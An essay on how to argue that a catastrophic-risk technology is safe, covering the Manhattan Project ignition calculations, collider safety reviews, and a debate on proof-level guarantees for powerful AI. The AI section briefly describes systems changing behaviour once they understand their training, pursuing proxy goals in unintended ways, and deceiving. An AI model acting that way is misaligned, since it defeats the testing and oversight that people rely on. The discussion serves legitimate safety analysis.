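# How to show that a risky technology is safe: proof of impossibility and reasoning from base rates

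## Two ways to argue that a technology is safe

Some technologies carry a small chance of a very large disaster, so somebody has to judge whether they are safe enough before anyone uses them. One kind of argument for safety tries to prove that the disaster cannot happen. The other estimates how likely it is, from how often comparable things have gone wrong or from the range of possible outcomes. Engineers, scientists and regulators use both, often for the same machine.

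Suppose a laboratory wants to run a new device for the first time. The test would be useful, but under a theory that competent physicists take seriously, though few believe it, the test could also start a process that nobody could stop. A smaller trial would not settle the question, because the process cannot start below a certain size. The laboratory must decide whether to run the test. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, faced this kind of decision when they asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

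One way to argue that a technology is safe is a proof of impossibility, which shows that the harmful outcome cannot occur if stated assumptions hold. For example, if a furnace's fuel can heat its wall to at most 900 degrees and the wall melts at 1,400, the wall cannot melt. Showing this requires no records of earlier furnaces. But an assumption may be false. If the designer overlooked a second source of heat, the wall could melt even though the reasoning is valid. Many arguments of this type don't prove impossibility but give a risk bound, which is an upper limit on the probability of harm. The true probability may be far lower, or zero, so a bound of one in a thousand does not mean that one test in a thousand would cause harm.

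The director might instead reason from base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases, called the reference class. If 3 out of 1,000 dams of some type burst within fifty years, then 3 in 1,000 is a sensible first estimate for the next dam of that type. The choice of class matters more for some questions than for others. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts car accidents, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on the past data chosen, with political events, where it is hard to say which class applies at all.

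Even when a machine has no track record, its parts may have one. An analyst can then list the ways the system could fail (for example, a valve sticks and the backup pump does not start) and work out the probability of each from the records of valves and pumps. Counting possible designs or outcomes relies even less on experience. A counting argument concludes that an outcome is likely because most of the outcome space, the full set of ways things could turn out, consists of outcomes of that kind. Some arguments about the goals that AI systems might acquire take this form. A count of possibilities gives a probability only when there is a reason to weight the possibilities in a particular way. For example, most arrangements of a pile of bricks are not houses, but that does not make a house unlikely when builders are arranging the bricks.

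### Who must show what, and which mistake is worse

People arguing about safety often confuse the standard of evidence with the burden of proof. The standard of evidence is how strong the case for safety must be before the technology may be used. The burden of proof determines whether those who call the technology safe or those who call it dangerous must make the case. The two can vary independently. For example, a regulator could place the burden on the laboratory but accept a fairly modest case from it.

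When there is little evidence of any kind, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. The test goes ahead if the objectors bear it and waits if the laboratory does. Either rule becomes absurd if applied strictly. A laboratory that had to refute every disaster anyone could describe would never run anything, because disasters are easy to invent. Objectors who had to demonstrate a disaster might be able to do so only by causing it. A workable rule is to split the burden, so that an objector must first offer a plausible mechanism and the laboratory must then answer it. In the example above, the respectable theory provides that mechanism.

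There are also two ways to be wrong. A false alarm stops a technology that would have done no harm, while a missed danger allows one that ends in disaster. For any given body of evidence, a stricter standard for safety leads to fewer missed dangers but more false alarms. The statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because their meaning depends on which hypothesis is being tested. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) recommends accepting more false negatives to avoid false positives. The hypothesis in that paper is that a research programme for making advanced AI safe will work, so a false positive is a programme that people pursue and that then unexpectedly fails. The paper is therefore recommending more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers.

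It can be reasonable to forecast that a disaster probably won't happen, but that isn't enough to show that a technology is safe. People who think a disaster is merely unlikely can overlook the danger, just like people who are sure it won't happen. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* includes an example from the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when a headline focused on the alarm on social media. A journalist who put the chance of a devastating pandemic at only 10% could have reported that chance instead, and it would have been bigger news.

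### The arithmetic of going ahead

The simplest decision rule compares an expected loss with a benefit. Write *p* for the probability of catastrophe, *L* for the loss if it happens and *B* for the benefit of going ahead. Then go ahead only if

*p* × *L* < *B*.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applies the same reasoning to someone who wants to skate on a frozen lake and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is exactly as good as a soaking is bad, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the skater should try the ice. If the soaking is five times as bad, the sum is 4 − 5 = −1, which is negative, so the skater should stay on the bank even though the estimated odds of the ice breaking are the same.

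For the laboratory, suppose the benefit is worth 10,000 lives and the catastrophe would kill everyone, about 8 billion people. The highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is then 10,000 divided by 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 800,000. Counting the people who would have lived later makes the loss larger, and a loss ten times as large lowers the limit to 1 in 8 million. The test can proceed if an upper bound on the probability is below the limit, but a bound above it leaves the question open, because the true probability might still be low enough.

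One objection is that the rule treats not going ahead as free of risk. People die while they wait for a cure, and a delayed technology might have protected them from some other catastrophe. Suppose the technology would save the 10,000 lives evenly over ten years, and *p* is one in a million. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, so the technology passes the test. But a one-year delay would mean only 1,000 more deaths, and if a year of further checks would halve the risk, it would reduce the expected loss by 4,000 lives. The director should therefore wait, even though going ahead at once is better than never going ahead.

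Suppose the technology would also lower the chance of an unrelated catastrophe of the same size, such as a pandemic, by one in a million in each of the ten years. That would save another 8,000 lives a year on average. A year's delay would then lose 9,000 lives to save 4,000, so the director should go ahead now. Over the ten years the benefit rises to 90,000 lives, and the ceiling on *p* rises ninefold, from 1.25 to 11.25 in a million. The objection can therefore change the answer, but anyone who argues for speed on these grounds needs evidence that the technology would reduce the other risk, and by how much.

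Another objection is that nobody can justify a value for *p*. Jeffrey reports that the most influential school of statisticians in his day held that in many cases there are no reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Abraham Wald, a member of that school, proposed choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, which doesn't require such probabilities. Jeffrey describes this "minimax" rule as a counsel of extreme pessimism. In the laboratory example, going ahead would kill 8 billion people if the worrying theory is right, while stopping would at most mean failing to save 10,000. Minimax therefore forbids the test unless someone can rule out the catastrophe, which is very nearly a demand for a proof of impossibility. But this demand makes sense only if stopping is safe. If stopping could also lead to extinction, the worst cases are equally bad and minimax gives no guidance.

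### Rudner and Jeffrey on how much evidence is enough

Jeffrey's skater was part of a reply to Richard Rudner, another philosopher of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had argued that weighing the consequences of error is part of science itself, and not only of decisions about how to use it. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

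Rudner's examples come from factory inspection. People want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they will settle for less with a batch of belt buckles. Rudner argued that statisticians make the same choice when they pick a significance level, the cut-off that limits how often a test will lead to a certain kind of mistake. The usual levels were 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and he cited a textbook of the time according to which none of them had a rigid theoretical justification. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether any of them had consciously put the question in that form.

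Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid the value judgment by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is and leaving someone else to decide whether that is good enough. In his view, reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which itself requires a value judgment.

Jeffrey nonetheless used Rudner's own argument to deny that scientists accept hypotheses at all. Consider the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. How bad it would be to accept this wrongly depends on whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify. The same evidence might justify vaccinating the monkeys but not the children. A general scientific law bears on countless decisions, so there is no single measure of how bad it would be to accept it in error. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist's proper task is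 to assign probabilities, and that acceptance is really a choice of action by whoever has to act. He did not claim that this position was fully satisfactory.

Jeffrey seems right on the main point, which matters for safety decisions because a threshold such as 1.25 in a million belongs to a particular use of a technology. The same reactor design could be acceptable in a desert and unacceptable beside a city, even if engineers believe the same things about it in both places. Rudner's answer about reported probabilities is weaker than it looks, since a person can be 80% confident of rain without holding any further hypothesis about that 80%. But his answer is partly right. Whoever publishes a probability of catastrophe had to stop checking at some point, and when to stop depends on how bad a mistake would be. A figure of one in a million is stronger evidence after a year of hostile review than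 after an afternoon's work.

### Whether powerful AI needs a proof

In 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, observed that people in AI safety who call for "proof-level guarantees" before anyone builds powerful AI could mean two things. The normative claim is that building it without such guarantees would be irresponsible, because extinction would be so bad and the risk is plausible. The empirical claim is that running a powerful AI system without something like a proof that it will be beneficial makes catastrophe nearly inevitable. Shah was unsure about the normative claim, because powerful AI might reduce other risks to human survival. He rejected the empirical claim, and found that some people who seemed to hold it meant only the normative one when he pressed them.

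He also sketched the best short case he could for the empirical claim. Powerful AI will change the world, so its effects will be very good or very bad. Getting human values slightly wrong ruins the result, so the very bad outcomes are far more likely. Only a proof could rule all of them out. Shah said he would probably agree if the only way to build AI were to write down a goal and hand it to a perfect optimiser, a system that finds whatever action best serves the goal as written, but he thought developers had many other options.

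Rejecting the empirical claim that catastrophe is nearly inevitable does very little to settle the normative claim. In an interview that August, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those who now worry about the long-term future. But the remaining 10% is 80,000 times the ceiling in the laboratory example, and under the simple rule the benefit would have to be worth 800 million lives to justify it.

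Several people replied to Shah, and much of the disagreement was about testing. One respondent argued that tests on today's systems will mislead, because behaviour may change abruptly once a system is capable enough to understand its own training. Shah expected less catastrophic failures with the same underlying causes to come first, and expected people to notice and fix them. This disagreement depends on whether each dangerous kind of failure first appears in a form that people survive, and the respondent saw no argument that it would. A system might harmlessly pursue a stand-in for what its designers want until it becomes capable enough to satisfy the stand-in in ways nobody intended.

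The same respondent defended a lower standard of evidence for danger than for safety. A fairly rough argument that a system is dangerous would be reason enough not to switch it on, but an argument for switching it on should rest on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together guarantee against catastrophic failure. The arithmetic above supports this as long as the loss is much larger than the benefit, because a loose argument for danger can easily raise *p* above one in a million, and only a very tight argument for safety can bring it back down. Shah thought the position reasonable, but pointed out that it concerned the normative claim. He also doubted that it would affect any decision, since he expected developers to deploy such systems with less confidence than they should have, whatever anyone concluded about standards.

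Another respondent accepted the empirical claim, though for an unusual reason. In this respondent's view, the proofs themselves would contribute little but would be a sign of understanding, because people who understood a system well enough to predict that it was safe could prove it with little extra work. On this view, engineers trust a bridge mainly because they know the principles behind it, and they use tests to catch slips and effects they overlooked. Engineers also build in margins, such as making a beam twice as strong as necessary, but nobody knows which number to double to make an AI system safer. Shah replied that ideas like "deception" may have no clean definition to prove anything about, although clear cases are easy to recognise. A proof has to cover every situation the system could meet, while a test needs to examine only one at a time.

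Others looked for something between proof and testing. One pointed out that translating "this system will be beneficial" into mathematics is informal work in which people make mistakes, so proving narrower properties and searching hard for design flaws might give about as much confidence as a proof of the broad claim. Another thought that catastrophe was not unlikely without proof, but not nearly inevitable either, and proposed proving safety within a mathematical model of the particular system. Experiments and knowledge from neuroscience, evolutionary biology and physics would then have to show that the model's assumptions hold for the real machine.

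## A calculation from physics: could a bomb ignite the air?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, brought a small group of theoretical physicists to Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) repeats the tradition that the group quickly decided it was and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb would use the heat of a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, which also releases energy. Edward Teller, one of the physicists, asked whether that heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse as well. If each fusion heated the air enough to cause more fusions, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

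Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the sun, was also at the meeting. In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and he thought that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Compton, however, wrote that he and Oppenheimer talked it over by a lake in Michigan and concluded that they needed further experiments, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

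Bethe's reason was that nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly, because each contains seven protons. Two of them need about 8.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy to get close enough to fuse. The air around an early atomic bomb would reach about a million degrees, which gives each nucleus an average of about 0.0001 MeV. Quantum mechanics allows nuclei to fuse at lower energies, by a process called tunnelling, but the physicist George Gamow had shown that the chance of this falls very steeply as the energy drops.

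### Energy gained against energy lost

The fullest early version of the argument is a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known as LA-602. LA-602 assumes that something has already heated a region of air, and examines whether fusion would then supply energy faster than the air lost it. If the losses are always larger, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

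Physicists knew too little about some of these processes to calculate them exactly, so the authors exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They concentrated on nitrogen because oxygen and the rare gases are more stable and would yield little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways, each releasing a different amount of energy. The authors assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, the amount released when the two nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). They set aside one reaction that yields more, because it is rare and its extra energy leaves as gamma rays, which would not keep the reaction going.

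They also needed the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen, so they used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In doing so, they assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. In one version of the calculation they kept this value even at low energies, where repulsion would keep most nuclei apart. In another they reduced it at energies below the repulsion barrier, as Gamow's theory requires.

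The energy gained each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is then

gain = ½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and ⟨*σv*⟩ is the average product of the cross section and the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The formula includes a factor of one half because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, the nuclei approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres a second. With a cross section of 2 barns, each nucleus would react within about 7 microseconds, and the gain would be about 1.3 million MeV per nucleus per second.

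The main energy loss is through the electrons. At these temperatures they have come loose from their atoms, and they give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The loss would be largest if the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, but fusion heats the nuclei first, and they pass energy to the much lighter electrons only slowly. The calculation therefore uses a lower temperature for the electrons. For each temperature of the nuclei, it sets the electron temperature so that the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and uses that rate as the loss.

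The loss was larger than the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, called the safety factor, was very large in moderately hot air but fell as the temperature rose, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at around 10 MeV. The abstract, reprinted in part in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, calls this fall the only "disquieting feature" of the result.

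They checked other ways for the air to burn. Hydrogen is scarce in the atmosphere, but a bomb over the ocean could throw up clouds of steam. They found that reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen would add less energy than they had already assumed for nitrogen alone. They also considered whether particles from one fusion could strike fresh nitrogen and set off more reactions. They had measurements for neutrons and alpha particles hitting nitrogen, and the cross sections never rose above about an eighth of a barn.

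### How much air a bomb would have to heat

The factor of 1.6 is small, but it applies to air at a temperature that no bomb could produce over a large enough region. If the hot region is too small, the alpha particles escape and carry their energy away. An alpha particle from this reaction travels about 57 metres in air, so the calculation uses a sphere of that radius.

A rough calculation shows that a bomb would release far too little energy to heat the sphere enough. The sphere contains about 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei, and at a temperature of 10 MeV each has an average energy of 15 MeV. Heating the nuclei alone would therefore take as much energy as 18,000 megatons of TNT. The Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, released about 20 kilotons, so it would have needed to be some 900,000 times larger. The paper also estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could go into producing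 such a temperature, which raises that factor to nearly 100 million. According to the paper, a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb. But even if all its energy had gone into the air, the largest hydrogen bomb ever exploded, a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons in 1961, would have supplied less than a three-hundredth of the energy needed.

In a passage quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the paper adds that a bomb capable of such heating would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and that even this would not be enough. In a large volume of hot air, radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off some of their energy. This process, called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton, would increase the losses as the fire grew.

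Bethe (1946) made a simpler case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, starting from the temperature a bomb would actually produce. This was a million degrees, well below the 20 million or so that physicists then estimated for the centre of the sun, where hydrogen takes billions of years to burn. Even if a bomb heated water to 20 million degrees, he wrote, the most likely reactions would fall short of making up for the radiation loss by a factor of at least 10²⁶. His margin is so much larger than 1.6 because he did not assume an impossibly high temperature. The two arguments also protect against different mistakes. The result in LA-602 would still have held if Bethe had badly underestimated how hot the air would get. If nitrogen fused more readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed, the bomb would still have been far too small to heat the air they considered.

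LA-602 nevertheless ends with reservations. It considers it remotely possible that the air could keep a reaction going through a "less simple mode of burning" than the one it analyses. It also warns that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres could still do worldwide damage through the shock to the earth and radioactive contamination. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread is even less likely, but that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" make further work highly desirable.

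### What the scientists knew in July 1945

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it cannot be the document used to clear the test. Retellings sometimes get the order wrong. The web page *forestalling atmospheric ignition*, for example, places the report six months before the explosion.

There is less evidence about the wartime work. Bethe did his own calculation in 1942. He recalled that Teller later put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski's work settled it. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which probably used similar reasoning, but it is unclear how closely it resembled LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke judge that ignition "could not be deemed impossible" at the time of Trinity, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

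Bethe was less doubtful. He told Horgan that the idea of igniting the air never crossed his mind at the test, where he worried that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. But James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project, was surprised by how long the flash lasted and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

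Teller gave a more measured account in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility that the hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. He thought the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He had a motive to say this, because it made the hydrogen bomb look safer by comparison. Still, he was almost certainly right about the extrapolations. Bethe's case was already strong in 1945, because it needed only the temperature of the air and a well-tested theory of repulsion between nuclei, but physicists had fewer measurements to support it than they would have later.

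### Three chances in a million

Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be. A popular answer is that they would tolerate three chances in a million of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She based the article on what she described as an interview with Compton.

Later writers report Compton's figure differently. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton set a limit of three in a million in advance, and the project would go ahead only if the calculated chance was lower. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds were slightly less than one in three million, which is a ninth of the other figure and a result rather than a limit. Buck seems to have written that the calculations came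 out slightly below the acceptable level, which fits the first version better.

A limit of three in a million would have been fairly lax. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, or many more if people who would have lived later also count. In Buck's account, Compton also said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis "than to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Someone who meant that literally would not have accepted even a three-in-a-million chance.

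The evidence suggests that no one ever calculated such a probability. LA-602 gives a ratio of losses to gains but does not convert it into odds. Many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his memoirs, published three years earlier, almost word for word, which led the *Nautilus* writer to wonder how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and insisted in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In the 1991 interview, Bethe added that Compton never stopped worrying because he had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's better one.

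If Bethe was right about that, the official best known for putting a number on the danger was also among those who knew least about the argument against it. LA-602 stayed classified until February 1973, so for fourteen years readers of Buck's article could compare it with Bethe's short 1946 piece but not with the full calculation.

### Challenges and checks

Percy Bridgman, a physicist known for his work on high pressures, raised the matter with Bethe in March 1946, when the US Navy was planning to explode an atomic bomb under water. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what would happen in conditions so new. He also thought that the case for taking even a slight risk of this kind looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned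 that scientists had relied on a flimsy argument.

Bridgman's objection is hard to answer because he was asking about mechanisms nobody had thought of, which better measurements of nitrogen could not rule out. But the same objection applies to any experiment under untested conditions, and he offered no mechanism that others could examine. Teller had offered one in 1942, so Bethe could test it.

Some of the measurements that LA-602 had lacked came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that one of the experimenters, Alexander Zucker, was not told why anyone wanted the data. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so halving the value they used would raise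 the smallest safety factor from 1.6 to 3.2.

In November 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and asked for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory replied a month later in a letter to the government's energy research agency, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff had simulated a 375-megaton source that released its energy in a fraction of a microsecond. They set the nitrogen cross section at five times the geometric size of the nuclei for energies above the barrier, and at 1 barn even for energies far below it, where fusion is extremely rare. For the other reactions they used 10 to 1,000 times the measured values. The air still cooled almost at once, and the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the source's energy.

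Batzel also addressed a proposal by another physicist, J. R. McNally, that came close to the "less simple mode of burning" that LA-602 had left open. McNally had suggested a chain in which particles from one reaction would trigger the next, so the air would not have to stay hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse with each other. Batzel answered that the measured cross sections were more than ten times too small to sustain the chain, that the particles would slow down too quickly, and that other reactions would absorb them. For the sea, his staff calculated that the reaction would die out even with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily in sea water, and that it would not spread even in a sea of pure heavy water.

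Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a more general analysis in 1979. They worked out the conditions under which a nuclear reaction could travel indefinitely through a layer of gas or liquid, whether the matter and its radiation are at similar temperatures or the matter is much hotter. The Earth's air and oceans did not meet these conditions under any circumstances. To ignite, the oceans would need about twenty times their actual concentration of deuterium and an initial energy release of 20 million megatons. This is more informative than finding that one particular bomb is safe, because it shows how far conditions would have to change before ignition became possible.

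### Similar calculations that went wrong

The physicists who dismissed atmospheric ignition made other predictions about fusion, and several were badly wrong. Oppenheimer's group left Berkeley in 1942 believing that they had found one way to make a hydrogen bomb "that can be guaranteed to work", as Chadwick and colleagues recount, but building one took another decade. Bethe told Horgan that the physicists had expected liquid deuterium to ignite easily and later found it very difficult. If deuterium is harder to ignite than they had thought, and nitrogen is much harder to ignite than deuterium, the air is safer than they had believed.

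They made the opposite error about tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen. Measurements during and just after the war showed that at the relevant energies deuterium fuses with tritium about a hundred times more readily than with itself. Bethe at first did not believe the early results. The cause was a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei are unusually likely to react, and Chadwick and colleagues write that nobody could have predicted it before it was measured. The cross section peaks at 5 barns, while LA-602 gives only 2 barns for nitrogen, whose nuclei are much larger. The geometric size of a nucleus is therefore a generous estimate of its cross section but not a strict upper limit.

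In his 1946 article, Bethe described an unexpected resonance as the greatest danger in theoretical estimates at low energies, but argued that even the strongest possible resonance would leave water and air many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. A surprise like the one with tritium would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6 but made little difference to a margin of 10²⁶.

The best-known error came on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. The designers predicted a yield of 5 or 6 megatons, but the bomb produced about 15 because an isotope of lithium in the fuel that they had treated as inert also reacted. Clark (2001), in the mailing-list post *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, cites the memoir of Bernard O'Keefe, who saw nearly all the American tests, for the claim that the designers expected 5 megatons if everything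 went perfectly.

LA-602 and the yield calculation for Castle Bravo had different aims, so Bravo does not show that LA-602 was careless. The Bravo designers wanted to predict the yield, so they used the values they thought most likely. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for an upper limit on the energy that fusion could supply. A similar upper limit on Bravo's yield would have counted all the lithium as fuel unless measurements ruled it out.

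But exaggerating every number protects only against errors in the numbers that were included, not against leaving out a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 omitted the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction could not have set the air on fire, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of that carbon in the atmosphere.

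LA-602 is therefore a proof of impossibility that puts an upper bound on the energy gained, shows that the losses exceed it by some margin, and assumes that known physics includes every important reaction. A safety factor of 1.6 means that the gain could be 60% larger than assumed before the reaction could sustain itself, but it doesn't measure how likely that is. A bound on the risk would also have to allow for argument error, the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake, which later writers on particle colliders expressed as a formula.

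### A dispute over the story in 2026

People now often compare AI to this episode. When a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in 2026, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao said that companies in the United States could probably coordinate, but that an arms race with China was the greater threat. He compared this race to the Manhattan Project, writing that its scientists thought they might ignite all the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway.

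A critic replied that only part of this was true. According to the critic, the scientists did consider the possibility, but before detonating the bomb they had found with reasonable certainty that the probability was zero. The reaction they had feared was also nuclear fusion involving nitrogen, not burning involving oxygen.

The critic is right on the main point. Bethe had found a strong physical reason to dismiss the danger three years before the test, and the people who understood his reasoning do not seem to have thought they were gambling. "Zero" is too strong, though. The critic relied mostly on LA-602, a report written after the test that ends with a call for further work, and Teller thought the conclusions of 1945 had rested on longer extrapolations. More accurately, the scientists had shown that ignition was impossible if their physics was right, and they had good reason to think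 it was.

Zhao's larger worry, that rivalry leads people to take excessive risks, does not depend on this example, which gives it only mixed support. According to *Nautilus*, Compton and Oppenheimer decided in 1942 that they had to continue because Germany might build a bomb first, and that they would work out the risk along the way. The race therefore led them to continue before they had worked out the risk. But the check took place well before there was a bomb to test, and the result was reassuring.

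Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, advises treating the project as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map. He notes that newer technologies such as AI are not weapons, that companies may develop them instead of warring governments, and that the world is not on the brink of total war. The safety argument also differs. Teller worried about a specific reaction, and Bethe could compare the energy it needed with the energy available, using a theory that experiments had already confirmed for lighter nuclei. To argue the same way, an AI developer would need a quantity that must exceed some threshold before a catastrophe can happen, and a reliable upper limit on that quantity.

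## Natural experiments: cosmic rays and particle colliders

The wartime physicists had to rely on calculation, because nobody had ever set off an atomic bomb. When people began to worry about particle colliders, physicists could also point to something like a record of past trials. A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than colliders reach. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have destroyed some already.

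A cosmic ray needs an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a proton collision in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10²² of these rays have hit it. Physicists expected each of the LHC's two main detectors to see about 10¹⁷ collisions in total. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) therefore estimates that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and 10³¹ in the visible universe.

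If none of 100,000 equivalent programmes destroyed the Earth, the chance that the next one will is probably not much above 1 in 100,000. This bound needs almost no theory about what the collisions might produce. But it assumes that natural collisions resemble artificial ones in every way that matters, and that somebody would be around to notice if one had caused a disaster.

### Two reports on a collider in New York

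In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He also mentioned another possibility, an exotic particle called a strangelet, though he thought a disaster "not plausible". The legal scholar Eric Johnson writes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that journalists then flooded the laboratory with questions, and its director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to report on the dangers. They finished by the end of September. Their revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), covers three possible disasters.

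"Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" dismissed black holes by calculation. Even if all the energy of a collision went into the smallest possible space, gravity would be 10²² times too weak to form one. The second danger was that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision might then tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Theory alone could not firmly exclude this, so the review used cosmic rays, following a method that Piet Hut and Martin Rees had published in 1983. It estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose past could have affected the Earth. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the natural ones gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger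 the change.

Ruling out danger from strangelets took more work. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down, and a strangelet would also contain many of a third kind, called strange. Some physicists suspected that this strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, absorb it, take in electrons until it was negative again, and then repeat the process, in the worst case until it had converted the Earth. A positive strangelet would be harmless in ordinary matter, because it would repel nuclei. A catastrophe therefore required strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter, those lumps to be negative, and a collision to make one.

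Jaffe and colleagues thought that each of these was unlikely, the last most of all. Collisions at RHIC are extremely hot and strangelets would be cold, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. They also estimated how often the right particles would clump together by accident. In earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron made a clump about 50 times rarer, and Jaffe and colleagues assumed that each unit of strangeness would make it 5 times rarer. A plausible dangerous strangelet would have a mass number of 20 and contain 22 strange quarks. Since collisions routinely produce clumps of two, it would need 18 more particles, and its frequency would be 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or about one in 10⁴⁶ collisions. That implies a probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over the life of RHIC.

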